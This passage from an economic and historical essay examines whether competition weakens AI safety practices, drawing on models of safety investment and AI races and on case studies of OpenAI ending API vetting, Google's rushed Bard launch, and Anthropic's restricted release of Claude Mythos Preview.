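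Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, question another of the model's assumptions, that customers can see how each supplier behaves. If customers know only the industry's average conduct, a firm that behaves better pays the full cost but, in a market of ten firms, gets only a tenth of the credit. Adding firms therefore makes conduct worse if customers care about ethics. In one example, with customers' concern set at 1 and the firm's own at 0.5, the formula gives a monopolist a conduct score of 1.22 and each of ten competitors 0.45, where 0 means no effort. If customers prefer unethical suppliers, adding firms improves conduct, because a firm that behaves unethically also gets only a tenth of the benefit.

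AI customers probably notice every time a provider refuses a harmless request but seldom learn what misuse it prevented. If so, each provider bears the full commercial cost of annoying customers but shares the credit for safety with its rivals, which is the combination most likely to make competition harmful. Ponthiere and Stevens (2025) go further in *The morality of markets. A critique*, arguing that markets transmit moral values too imperfectly to produce enough ethical conduct, even when some suppliers are highly ethical, and that competition drives those suppliers out.

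### Who pays for safety when other businesses use the model?

An AI provider often sells to companies that build their own products on its model, so more than one company can invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one provider and several competing business customers. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that sometimes gives people bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When this happens, the agencies face fines or damage to their reputation, and the provider does not.

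The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each agency separately over a fee for access. Each agency can add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. Tsoy assumes that an agency's cost per sale is

> cost = a + b / N^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *N* is the effective amount of safety data. More data always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before. The provider's data also counts for less than the agencies' own, because it is less specific to travel.

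The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, and those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. Having more agencies can still reduce what each one spends on safety through the rent effect, because each earns less.

The provider may invest too little in safety. It gains from a safer model only through higher fees, which it negotiates after spending the money, so each agency keeps part of the benefit. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and gets half of the value its work creates, the agencies still do some safety training themselves, and the effect of the provider's data grows with the square root of its quantity. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider will collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The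 agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more data, but they don't because each bargains separately.

In this model, more bargaining power makes the provider invest more, because it keeps a larger share of the benefit. More customers have the same effect, since one round of training serves all of them. But if the provider trains the model so thoroughly that the agencies do no training themselves, strong competition between the agencies can lead the provider to invest more than would maximise industry profit, rather than less.

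An appendix covers the case of several providers. An agency can then threaten to switch to a rival, which forces its provider to accept a lower fee. But the provider still invests the same amount in safety, because extra safety makes the model more valuable to the agency by the same amount as before, and the provider gets the same share of that increase. This resembles the result in Dewatripont and Tirole in that competition reduces the provider's profit without changing what it gains from being slightly safer.

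The appendix result requires switching to be difficult. Otherwise the providers would undercut each other until none made a profit and they left the market. Tsoy suggests that limited computing capacity could make switching difficult, since a rival with full data centres would find it very expensive to take on another customer. Abundant capacity could therefore remove this condition. Even when fees fall, they must cover the cost of safety training, and a provider that cannot cover it will leave, like the one that could not afford its vetting team. Open-weight models also lower fees. An agency that switches to one usually ends up with less safety training overall, because it no longer benefits from the provider's investment.

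Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. The model assumes that only the agencies pay for accidents, but moving part of the existing liability to the provider does not change investment, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees. The incentives still depend on someone in the supply chain paying. If a criminal uses an AI model to rob a stranger and neither the provider nor its business customer suffers for it, these incentives do nothing to prevent the crime. Tsoy also assumes that safety never makes the product less useful or turns away a customer, so the results apply better to reliability than to gatekeeping.

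### Races to build the technology first

In the models above, companies compete to sell something that already exists. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

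The teams also mind losing to one another. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but it could also represent commercial stakes. In a market where the winner takes nearly all the profit, *e* would be high even if the teams liked each other.

The table applies their formulas with *e* set at 0.5. A team can overtake most rivals by cutting corners when the range of capability is 1, but skill matters much more than risk-taking when the range is 5.

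| What teams know about capability | Range 1, two teams | Range 1, five teams | Range 5, two teams | Range 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster or leaves it unchanged. It lowers the chance only when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own ability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

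If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* measures how bad losing would be. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.5 makes the project completely safe. A capability lead therefore allows a team to be careful, but the team needs a bigger lead when losing would be worse.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply similar reasoning to AI companies. Competition rewards speed, which can reduce what each company invests in responsible development. They believe many companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. If so, the companies face a collective action problem in which each would slow down if the others did, but none wants to do so alone.

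Rents have opposite effects in the banking and race models because the bank already has them and the racing team is still trying to win them. A bank is careful in order to keep its valuable licence, while a team racing for a monopoly takes risks to finish first, and takes greater risks the more valuable the monopoly is. Weakening the winner's market power in advance would make the race safer, but it would also give the eventual winner less reason to be careful.

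### Which assumptions decide the answer?

| What varies | Competition makes providers less careful if… | Competition makes no difference, or makes them more careful, if… |
|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguard | It has a large fixed cost and providers are small | It means refusing customers already known to be risky |
| Consequences of a disaster | The provider would lose its future profits | Others would bear the loss, so those profits gave it no reason for care |
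| Rivals' scruples | One rival is much less careful and prices are close to cost | Rivals are similar and can adjust their prices |
| What customers see | They care about safety but know only the industry average | They can judge each provider, or prefer lax ones and know only the average |
| Stage of competition | Companies are racing and can win by cutting corners | Skill decides the race and teams know only their own ability |

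Today's leading AI companies are in two of these situations at once, because they sell existing models while racing to build better ones. The internal figures mentioned earlier suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have little current profit to protect, but investors expect large profits later. Those expected profits are a reason to be careful in Klein and Leffler's argument, since a scandal could destroy them, but a reason to hurry in the race model, where they are the prize. If a company thinks a scandal would cost it a tenth of its future profits and a six-month delay would cost it half, it has a financial reason to cut corners, however large those profits are.

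## Why did the vetting of API customers end between 2020 and 2023?

In 2020, every developer who wanted to launch a product on OpenAI's API needed the company's approval, but by early 2023 hardly any did. Over the same years, OpenAI's models became cheaper to run, its filters improved and rivals appeared, so reduced scarcity, better safeguards and competition could each explain the change.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for nearly nine months, by which time others had replicated it, according to KDnuggets' *Exploring GPT-3* (2020). OpenAI instead sold access to the much larger GPT-3 through its API, partly so that it could admit users gradually.

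### The waiting list and the production review

OpenAI used a waiting list to control who could experiment with GPT-3 through the API, and a production review to control which finished applications could go live. The reviewers asked about an application's risk, open-endedness and end users, whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

Open-endedness mattered because an application that accepts any prompt and returns as much text as the user wants is almost as useful to a spammer as GPT-3 itself. The spammer could sign up with one of OpenAI's customers instead of applying to OpenAI. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the topics or length of the output, filtering it, having a person check it, or restricting who could log in.

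Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, includes a sample application that answers questions using only a file of answers the developer has supplied. Under OpenAI's guidelines, such a narrow application was "almost-always approvable". But according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the company made clear in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

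By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The company still reviewed every application and required safeguards such as usage limits or user verification before launch. It had also built a content filter, which it set to be cautious even though this produced more false positives.

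The review was partly a safety measure, but Packt explains that it also helped OpenAI and its customers plan how much computing an application would need.

### How OpenAI removed the checks

| Date | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | Developers could experiment without joining a waiting list | Approval before an application went live |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers could launch without waiting for approval | Submitting the application for review |
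| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer had to register applications | Usage rules, monitoring and the threat of losing access |
| 1 March 2023 | OpenAI announced that it had removed pre-launch review | The same |

The last two dates seem to conflict. In March 2023, TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported that OpenAI "will" replace its pre-launch review with a largely automated system, but the changelog shows that developers could already launch without registering almost four months earlier.

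OpenAI most likely ended its pre-launch review in autumn 2022 and publicised the change in March 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, listed the end of the review among changes made over the previous six months, which include both October and November. ITPro's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT API for businesses at competitive price* quotes Altman saying "We've also removed our pre-launch review", and the changelog has no entry for March. But the announcement also referred to "the changes we announced today", which may be why TechCrunch treated the removal as new.

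OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If the review ended three weeks earlier, neither the surge in demand that followed the release nor the rush of competing chatbots can have caused it to end.

### Had monitoring become good enough?

OpenAI gave similar reasons at each step. When it dropped the waiting list, it credited progress on safeguards. Peter Welinder, its vice-president of products and partnerships, told Axios that the rate of misuse found so far was very low (Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021)). Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Both statements could be true, since hundreds would be a small share of the tens of thousands of developers on the platform.

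OpenAI was unprepared for much of this misuse. It had worried most about political disinformation, but it also had to deal with racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output to hinder long pieces of propaganda, but a pilot study then found that the caps made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

That experience is a good argument for monitoring. A reviewer sees a developer's description of an application, written to win approval before the public has used it, whereas monitoring covers what people do with it. OpenAI made this case in the notice that ended registration, which developers quoted on its forum in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company believed the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse" and would reduce friction.

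In March 2023 a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications under the old system. The review could still have had a large effect, because developers could read the rules and change a risky idea before submitting it. Packt's handbook has its readers do this with the sample application.

App review also caused friction for developers. In another forum thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled long delays for approval under the old system. Another worried that under the new one, they could spend months on an application and only then discover that it broke the rules.

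OpenAI's restrictions on content give its explanation some support. When it opened the API to more developers in November 2021, it prohibited adult content, saying its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material. It planned to permit more as its filters improved. If OpenAI had wanted only to increase sales, it would have had little reason to turn away that business, though it may also have been protecting its reputation.

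### Did OpenAI have capacity to spare?

The waiting list was long from the start. Flowrite's *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* quotes an August 2020 ZDNet article in which OpenAI said it had received tens of thousands of applications for API access. In *Broken Waitlist with GPT-3 needs Discussing*, a user who had waited for months complained that someone was selling access for $395 on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, which would have let buyers skip the vetting as well as the queue.

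However, the queue for access doesn't prove a shortage of chips, because OpenAI may have admitted people slowly even though it had the computing power to serve more of them. It told ZDNet that it was being careful about access while it learned what its models could do in practice. Its announcement in November 2021 discussed safeguards at length and did not mention capacity.

Events after ChatGPT fit a capacity explanation badly. In March 2023, OpenAI admitted that its service had fallen short of its own reliability standards for two months. If the cause was a shortage of computing, refusing a customer would again have lost OpenAI little revenue, yet the company was advertising that it had ended its review. Software faults could also have caused the poor reliability, but if there was a shortage, OpenAI did not resume vetting in response.

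### Rivals and falling prices

In August 2021 the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released a large language model, Jurassic-1, that anyone could sign up to try. Developers had to apply only if they wanted to serve large numbers of users. The company's announcement contrasted this with access to GPT-3, and the following month VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* (2021) presented Jurassic-1 as an alternative for people still waiting.

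OpenAI dropped its waiting list two months after that article but still reviewed applications before they went live. Its arrangement now resembled AI21's, under which anyone could experiment but developers had to apply for production use. The sequence suggests a competitive response, but OpenAI could have been planning the change before Jurassic-1 appeared.

On 1 September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of Davinci, its most expensive standard GPT-3 model, from 6 cents to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI told customers that its models had become cheaper to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is reducing the price of the GPT-3 API* instead emphasised the arrival of competitors. Both explanations may be right, since lower costs let a company cut its prices and competition gives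 it a reason to.

Pandey, in *OpenAI Slashes its Prices by 50%*, found that after the cut OpenAI was cheaper than Cohere, another provider, but still twice as expensive as GooseAI, which sold access to open models. Customers presumably stayed with OpenAI at that price because they thought its models were better. If so, OpenAI abolished the review even though it still had some market power.

Cheap text also makes vetting less worthwhile, even for a provider without rivals. Suppose a review takes an hour of staff time that costs $50. The table shows how much text a customer would have to buy to cover the review, ignoring the cost of running the model.

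| Price | Per 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed to bring in $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci before September 2022 | $0.06 | About 830,000 |
| Davinci from September 2022 | $0.02 | 2.5 million |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 | $0.002 | 25 million |

A developer with a small hobby project might never buy 25 million tokens. OpenAI could check such a customer's traffic automatically for very little money, but a reviewer would still take as long as before to read the application form. A provider that wants many small customers therefore has a reason to give up manual review even if no other provider is competing for them.

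OpenAI wanted to grow. Axios pointed out in 2021 that ending the waiting list should help OpenAI's business. TechCrunch wrote that by March 2023 Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment had increased the pressure on OpenAI to make a profit, and that OpenAI reportedly expected revenue of only $200 million that year.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 went from restricted to open access in about six months. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022. It then admitted 1,000 people a week. At that pace, reaching a million users would have taken 19 years. In the summer it started charging, which it said allowed it to admit over a million users. It dropped the waiting list in September.

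A month earlier the start-up Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. This may have hurried OpenAI into abolishing the waiting list, but OpenAI had begun expanding to a million users before Stable Diffusion came out. Charging for images made that expansion affordable, and would have done so even without a competitor.

OpenAI again credited its safeguards when it ended the waiting list for DALL-E 2. It said it had made its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent images and had developed new ways to detect misuse. Competition may have helped to end the waiting list, but OpenAI kept its filters in place afterwards, even though Stable Diffusion's users could switch theirs off.

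### Google's change of course

Google's dominant search business allowed it to wait before releasing a chatbot. In 2020 it announced one called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Google released Meena's successor, LaMDA, to the public in August 2022, but only as a limited version in a test app.

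Google's leaders have given several reasons for this caution. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI work, told staff in December 2022 that the "reputational risk" meant Google had to act more conservatively than a small start-up, Entrepreneur reported. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that the version of LaMDA he had seen was too toxic to release at the time, and that Google's work on search had perhaps given it a higher standard of quality.

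In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team before the company forced her out, attributed Google's caution to the lack of a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. The article adds that a chatbot giving a single answer leaves less room for advertising than a page of links. If so, caution cost Google little and may have protected its income.

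ChatGPT changed that calculation by threatening Google's search business. Google's review council for advanced technology met less than two weeks after ChatGPT launched, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, and Pichai declared a "code red". The forum post *NYT* quotes a New York Times report on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and created a "Green Lane" to speed up reviews.

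Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Google scored products on their readiness for release. Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her team in December 2022 that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness.

In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that she deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to their document. A group of senior leaders approved a limited launch, and Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

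The timing is more informative for Google than for OpenAI. Google became more willing to take risks within weeks of a rival's launch, too quickly for new data centres or much better filters to explain the change. Google's earlier caution fits Klein and Leffler's argument that future profits make a firm careful, because the main threat to its search profits was then a bad chatbot of its own. Once the main threat was a rival's good chatbot, protecting those same profits became a reason to move quickly.

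But Google was relaxing its standards for a consumer product, and much of the concern was that Bard would give ordinary users false or dangerous advice. That is different from vetting customers who might harm others. Two employees told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews at Google were still voluntary in April 2023, with exceptions that included Google Cloud's review of customer deals. So the best evidence that competition weakened caution concerns product testing, while at least one form of customer review continued after the code red.

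### From approval to monitoring

At OpenAI, the possible causes changed together, so their timing does not show which one mattered most. OpenAI removed the checks that made honest developers wait, but it kept its bans on uses such as spam, deception and malware, and it continued to monitor for violations and cut off offenders. Competition explains the removal of the checks well, because a developer who has to wait can try a competitor such as AI21. It explains why OpenAI kept the bans only if they cost the company little revenue, and OpenAI did not publish how much revenue it turned away.

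Better monitoring explains both parts, but it does not fully replace approval. It works well against spam, where the operator has to send thousands of requests and OpenAI can close the account after the first few hundred. It works badly when one answer is enough to do serious harm, because the user already has the answer by the time anyone investigates. Welinder told Axios that OpenAI could start "when the stakes are low" and build up its tools from there. That was a reasonable bet with GPT-3, but OpenAI has not applied the same approach to everything since. Its policies of October 2025 require prior approval for national security and intelligence uses.

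## Was Claude Mythos Preview withheld for safety or for lack of computing power?

In April 2026 Anthropic went back to choosing customers in advance and limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had picked. It said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. But Anthropic was also too short of computing power to serve its existing customers reliably, and some people suspected this was the real reason for the limit.

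### The terms of Project Glasswing

The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The 40 or so other organisations all build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave them the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. It offered up to $100 million of free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to *Release tension* (2026), an article on that month's restricted releases, this was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time.

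In its announcement, Anthropic gave safety as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview and did not mention a shortage of computing power. It said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that similar abilities would soon spread, so defenders needed to act first. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It hoped to sell models of the same class later, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

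In the 244-page system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic also attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, the decision did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic was using its discretion, so its motive is harder to check than if a rule had set a threshold that outsiders could compare with the test results.

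### How short of computing was Anthropic?

An AI company has to order data-centre capacity a year or two before it needs it, and a wrong guess is expensive. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought revenue could soon justify buying a trillion dollars' worth of computing if it kept growing tenfold a year. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he reasoned, the company would go bankrupt.

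Demand then grew much faster than he had planned for. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview published in June, he said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year. The planned rate was tenfold a year, or about 1.8-fold a quarter. If Anthropic had just enough capacity in January, expanded it as planned, and needed computing in proportion to revenue, demand would have been almost 70% above capacity by the end of March.

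On 2 April Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic restricted use at certain times of day and began charging business customers by consumption. Stratechery wrote that by the weekend after the Mythos announcement, X users were arguing about whether Anthropic had quietly made Claude worse.

A general release of Mythos would have added to the load on Anthropic's servers, especially if Anthropic had included it in flat-rate subscriptions. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected demand to overwhelm the servers until new capacity arrived, even at $25 and $125 per million tokens. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was delaying a wider release until it could provide the model reliably.

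How much more computing Anthropic would have needed depends on how much existing work customers would have moved to Mythos. Suppose they move a share *f* of it, and each of those tasks takes *r* times as much computing as before. Then, relative to the old total,

> computing needed = (1 − f) + r × f

| Share of work that moves | Same computing per task | Twice as much | Five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
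| 10% | No increase | +10% | +40% |
| 25% | No increase | +25% | +100% |
| 50% | No increase | +50% | +200% |

Judging by the price of Mythos, *r* could have been as high as five, but a better model may finish a task in fewer tokens. On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, Opus 4.6 used 4.9 times as many tokens as Mythos, so Mowshowitz calculates that the two cost about the same to use. For similar work, *r* might be close to one. The formula leaves out work that people would attempt only with a better model, so the true increase could be larger than the table shows.

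A shortage of computing power gives Anthropic a reason to limit sales but does not explain how it chose its customers. Anthropic could have sold a fixed amount of Mythos to whoever paid most. Instead it chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and gave away some of its scarce computing power. *Release tension* describes an Asian bank whose board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join, so Anthropic was probably turning away customers who would have paid the full price.

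But a company that can serve only fifty customers might still choose those fifty for safety reasons, so the choice of customers does not explain why there were so few. The choice was also good for Anthropic's business. Bloomberg's interviewer named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as Anthropic's biggest backers, and all four were launch partners. They also write or run much of the world's software, so a list based purely on security would probably have included them too.

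*Release tension* adds another commercial benefit of withholding a model. Coding tools such as Cursor let businesses switch easily between models, but they cannot offer a model they have no access to, so customers who want the best model may move to the developer's own tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. This benefit explains little about April, because ordinary customers could not get Mythos through Claude Code either.

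### How dangerous was the model?

Anthropic was worried about Mythos before it announced Project Glasswing. In March, Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post in an unsecured data store, in which the company said the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The draft shows that Anthropic did not make up the danger in April to excuse its outages. It is weaker evidence of the company's private reasoning, because Anthropic wrote it for the public. In the Bloomberg documentary *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says some of the first companies to try Mythos called it a "super weapon" and asked him not to release it.

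He gave more details at an event in New York on 5 May, reported in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). An earlier Claude model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mythos found almost 300. Anthropic knew of tens of thousands more in other software, whose owners had fixed only a small fraction of them. Attackers with access to Mythos could have used it to look for the same flaws. About six months earlier, Anthropic had already caught Chinese state-linked hackers trying to use Claude against American technology companies.

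Outside tests confirmed that Mythos was unusually capable but also found limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had it attack a small, weakly defended test network. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It got stuck in another of the institute's tests, and the institute expected it to struggle against strong defences. Mowshowitz thought the results made the model look slightly less dangerous than he had believed, but still thought a general release would have been unsafe.

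*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by early May outside analysis had suggested the model's advance might be less alarming than advertised. Mowshowitz pointed out that older models such as Opus 4.6 could also find many flaws, though simpler ones and less consistently. He thought Mythos stood out more for its ability to exploit the flaws it found, sometimes combining several with almost no human help. If so, the thousands of flaws cited in the announcement are less striking than they sound, but the case for restricting the model is still strong, because the damage comes from exploiting flaws.

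Anthropic's motive, though, depends on what the company believed in April. Even if it overestimated the danger, it could have withheld the model for safety reasons.

### What does low use of Mythos tell us?

Lee reports that Anthropic said it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. Amodei also said that Mythos used a very small share of the company's computing power and that its use could grow tenfold.

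The first part of that is plausible. In February, Fortune put Anthropic's 2026 revenue at around $10 billion, and revenue soon grew faster than that. Even if the partners used all $100 million of their free credits within four months, the credits would have equaled about 3% of sales in that period. Unless Mythos was priced far below its running cost, the partners' use cannot have needed much of Anthropic's computing power.

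But use was low because Anthropic let so few organisations in. Capacity for ten times as much use would be enough for about 500 organisations like the first 50. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose 200,000 of them each used a hundredth as much as an average early partner. Together they would use 40 times as much as the first 50 did, not counting anyone who wanted Mythos for ordinary programming.

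Amodei's statement is better evidence about the size of the programme. If Anthropic had enough computing power for 500 partners, a shortage does not explain why it started with 50. It added about 150 more on 2 June, which kept the total well below 500, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. So safety, or the work of checking and supporting each partner, probably kept Project Glasswing small, even if a shortage would have ruled out selling Mythos to everyone.

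### OpenAI restricted its hacking models too

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it said it had more computing power. Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI told investors that it had outpaced Anthropic in adding capacity, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery. Yet on 14 April OpenAI also limited a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4 to vetted users. It called its vetting programme Trusted Access for Cyber. By May, its restricted cyber offerings also included GPT-5.5-Cyber and Daybreak.

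A shortage of computing power would not explain this restriction well, though OpenAI may have exaggerated its advantage over Anthropic to impress investors, and may have too little computing even if it has more than Anthropic. OpenAI had launched the ordinary GPT-5.4 in March, and customers who could not get the cyber version could keep using the ordinary one. The ordinary version presumably needs about as much computing, so refusing those customers freed hardly any chips. Safety explains the restriction better, though publicity might too. *Release tension* suggests that OpenAI did not want to be outshone.

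In another way, the comparison supports the capacity explanation. OpenAI restricted specialised versions of its models, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos for every purpose, including harmless ones. OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic, and it released GPT-5.5, which Lichtenberg says did almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of the ability to carry out a complete cyberattack. But the companies may also have differed in how much they trusted their filters or how much risk they would accept, and a comparison of two companies cannot separate these causes.

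OpenAI's later restrictions are less useful for this purpose. The company held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 in late June, but Kahn (2026) reports that it did so at the US government's request.

### Did Fable 5 wait for safeguards or for chips?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June, two months after it announced Project Glasswing. It said its safeguards were now ready. But it had also been buying computing power as fast as it could, through deals with Google and Amazon and an agreement in early May to rent data-centre capacity from Elon Musk. Fortune put the price of the Musk deal at $4 billion, although another reported figure, $1.25 billion a month, would exceed that total in less than four months. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, which summarises an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao,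 gives an idea of the scale of the company's plans.

A contract's value does not show how many extra chips were serving customers by 9 June. Amodei told Bloomberg that a company with enough demand could get more computing power, but it "might just take a month or two". If that is right, capacity ordered when the shortage became severe would have arrived around when Fable 5 came out. The timing therefore fits the capacity explanation as well as it fits Anthropic's own.

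The shortage had not ended by then, however, and Anthropic planned to charge subscribers for Fable 5 by usage until it had more capacity. It could have rationed Mythos the same way in April, which suggests that something other than capacity prevented a general release. Mowshowitz had thought Anthropic might keep Mythos restricted for lack of computing power well after the danger had passed. Instead, Anthropic released a filtered model of the same class while it was still short of computing power and many of the flaws were unpatched.

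Fable 5, however, probably took less computing power to run than Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* gives its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. That was twice the price of an Opus model, whereas Mythos Preview was five times the price. If prices reflect computing use, moving half of Anthropic's existing work to Fable 5 would have increased the total by 50%, while moving it to Mythos Preview would have tripled it. Anthropic might have had enough computing power for a general release of Fable 5 but not of Mythos Preview. It could also have accepted a lower profit margin on Fable 5, in which case the price is a weaker guide to computing use.

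The timing also weakens the safety explanation. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. It released Fable 5 a week later, and a company does not normally solve a hard technical problem and launch the result that quickly.

The two can be reconciled. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it gave up some precision. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", even though this hindered some legitimate security and scientific work. If the filters worked, the public got Mythos-level help with most things but not with hacking. But a crude filter is easier to build than a precise one, so Anthropic might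 have been able to release a model with one sooner.

### Either reason could have been enough

Safety concerns and a shortage of computing power may both have pushed Anthropic towards a restricted release, with neither enough on its own. Or the decision may have been overdetermined, meaning that either reason was enough and Anthropic would have withheld Mythos from the public even without the other. Mowshowitz's account implies the second possibility, since he thought that a general release was unsafe and that Anthropic lacked the computing power for one anyway.

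If safety concerns and the chip shortage were each enough reason to withhold Mythos, Anthropic could honestly say that safety was its only reason. Once its leaders had decided the model was too dangerous, they would not have needed to ask whether they had enough chips to sell it. The shortage may still have made the decision easier, because withholding Mythos left more chips to serve Opus customers.

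Amodei told Bloomberg that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. Whether it did depends partly on how much computing Mythos needed. If Mythos cost customers five times as much as Opus and needed five times as much computing, a fully used chip would bring in the same revenue with either model. Withholding Mythos would then have cost Anthropic money only if it drove customers to rivals or kept new ones from signing up. If Mythos needed less than five times the computing, Anthropic also gave up some revenue on every chip.

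The episode therefore cannot refute the strong claim that safety gatekeeping ends without scarcity or market power. Anthropic was short of computing power, and Amodei guessed in May that it was one to three months ahead of other laboratories and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A clearer example of the company turning down money is its decision to cut off access in China, which Amodei told Bloomberg had cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue. That decision may also have helped Anthropic commercially, because it made Claude harder for Chinese developers to copy.

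Anthropic's internal records could show which reason mattered more, if they reveal what the company would have done with more chips or better filters.

| Internal record | Would suggest safety was decisive | Would suggest capacity was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of demand for Mythos from before April | Anthropic could have served it at a price it was willing to charge | Anthropic could not have served it at any such price |
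| Draft release plans | General release depended on filters passing tests | General release depended on chips arriving |
| Applications to join Project Glasswing | Anthropic rejected light users who failed security checks | Anthropic rejected secure organisations that would have used a lot of computing |
| Test results for Fable 5's filters | They first met Anthropic's standard shortly before 9 June | They met it earlier, and the launch waited |

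The draft release plans would be the most useful evidence. A forecast of a shortage would show only that capacity could have prevented a release, because Anthropic might not have used the forecast in its decision. The date of each document would also matter. By early April the outages were public and the company had already told early users about the danger, so anything written later could have been meant to justify a decision it had already made.

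## Did safeguards loosen in 2026 as capacity grew and rival models appeared?

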